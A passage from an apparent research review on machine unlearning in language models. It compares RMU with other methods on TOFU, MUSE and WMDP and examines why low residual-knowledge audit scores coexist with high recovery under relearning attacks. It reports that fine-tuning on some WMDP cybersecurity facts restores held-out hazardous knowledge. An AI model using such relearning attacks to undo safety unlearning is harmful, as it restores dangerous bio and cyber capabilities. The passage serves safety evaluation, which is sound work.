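The measures conflict most sharply on RMU. Goel and colleagues found that it left less residual knowledge than the other four methods they audited, on both TOFU and MUSE. But in several studies, fine-tuning RMU models restored most or all of their WMDP accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou, for example, regained 27 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 28 on Zephyr-7B, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. If more residual knowledge makes a model easier to attack, RMU models should be among the hardest to attack. Goel and colleagues don't report attack success for each method, so readers can't check whether RMU was an exception in that audit.

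The difference in datasets can't be the main explanation, even though models learn TOFU's facts in fine-tuning and WMDP's in pretraining. On Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, which the model had also learned in fine-tuning, RMU had a high recovery rate and gradient difference a low one, the reverse of the order in the audit. On TOFU, Lee and colleagues' RMU model kept a third of the knowledge as measured by UDS, and the RMU model in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* leaked more over 64 answers than any other method's model.

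The evidence better fits the explanation that the tests measure different things. The audit measures whether the activations show that a text belongs to the forget set, while the other tests measure whether the answers can be recovered. Lee and colleagues found little agreement between these two kinds of test when they scored eight methods with UDS and with a set of membership tests that compare each unlearned model with the retain model. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. UNDIAL, which trains the model on a copy of its own predictions with the right answer made less likely, had the most thorough erasure by UDS (0.871) but nearly the worst membership score (0.091).

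Even so, the difference in targets doesn't explain why RMU's membership signal is so weak. RMU is designed to scramble only forget-set activations, which should make membership easier to detect. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, RMU raised the model's perplexity on hazardous text about 10,000-fold and left it unchanged on Wikipedia text. Anyone who saw the model's output could have distinguished the two kinds of text.

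Their results also suggest that the low figure may reflect indiscriminate damage. On harmless text from the same fields as the hazardous material, perplexity rose about 100-fold, and the weights' sensitivity shifted by 6%, nearly as much as the 7% on the hazardous text. TOFU's retained authors closely resemble the forgotten ones. If RMU scrambles the activations for both, a probe can no longer tell them apart, and the audit counts the damage as successful removal. The low figure could also come from probes that settled on a constant output, a risk described earlier.

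The most directly supported explanation is that RMU leaves knowledge in the weights that doesn't appear in the activations. As described earlier, restoring either of the first two altered layers brought back most of the RMU model's accuracy. Sharma and Trivedi also did the reverse, putting the altered layers into the original model. Its accuracy stayed at 64% to 66% with any one of them and fell to 30% only with all three. Both results suggest that the unaltered layers still hold most of what the model needs to answer.

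Fine-tuning with held-out facts supports the same conclusion. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeats Deeb and Roger's test on a strengthened version of RMU, training on 80% of the WMDP cybersecurity facts and testing on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose from 28.0% to 50.5%, or from almost zero to 0.22 bits per question. Since the split is meant to keep the training facts from revealing the others, most of the gain probably came from knowledge still in the weights.

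The low audit result and the high recovery are therefore compatible. One could test this directly by auditing an RMU model, with the right answer as the audit's target, and repeating the audit after briefly fine-tuning the model on unrelated text. If the knowledge was in the weights all along, the information in the activations should rise sharply in the RMU model and hardly at all in a retain model. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.
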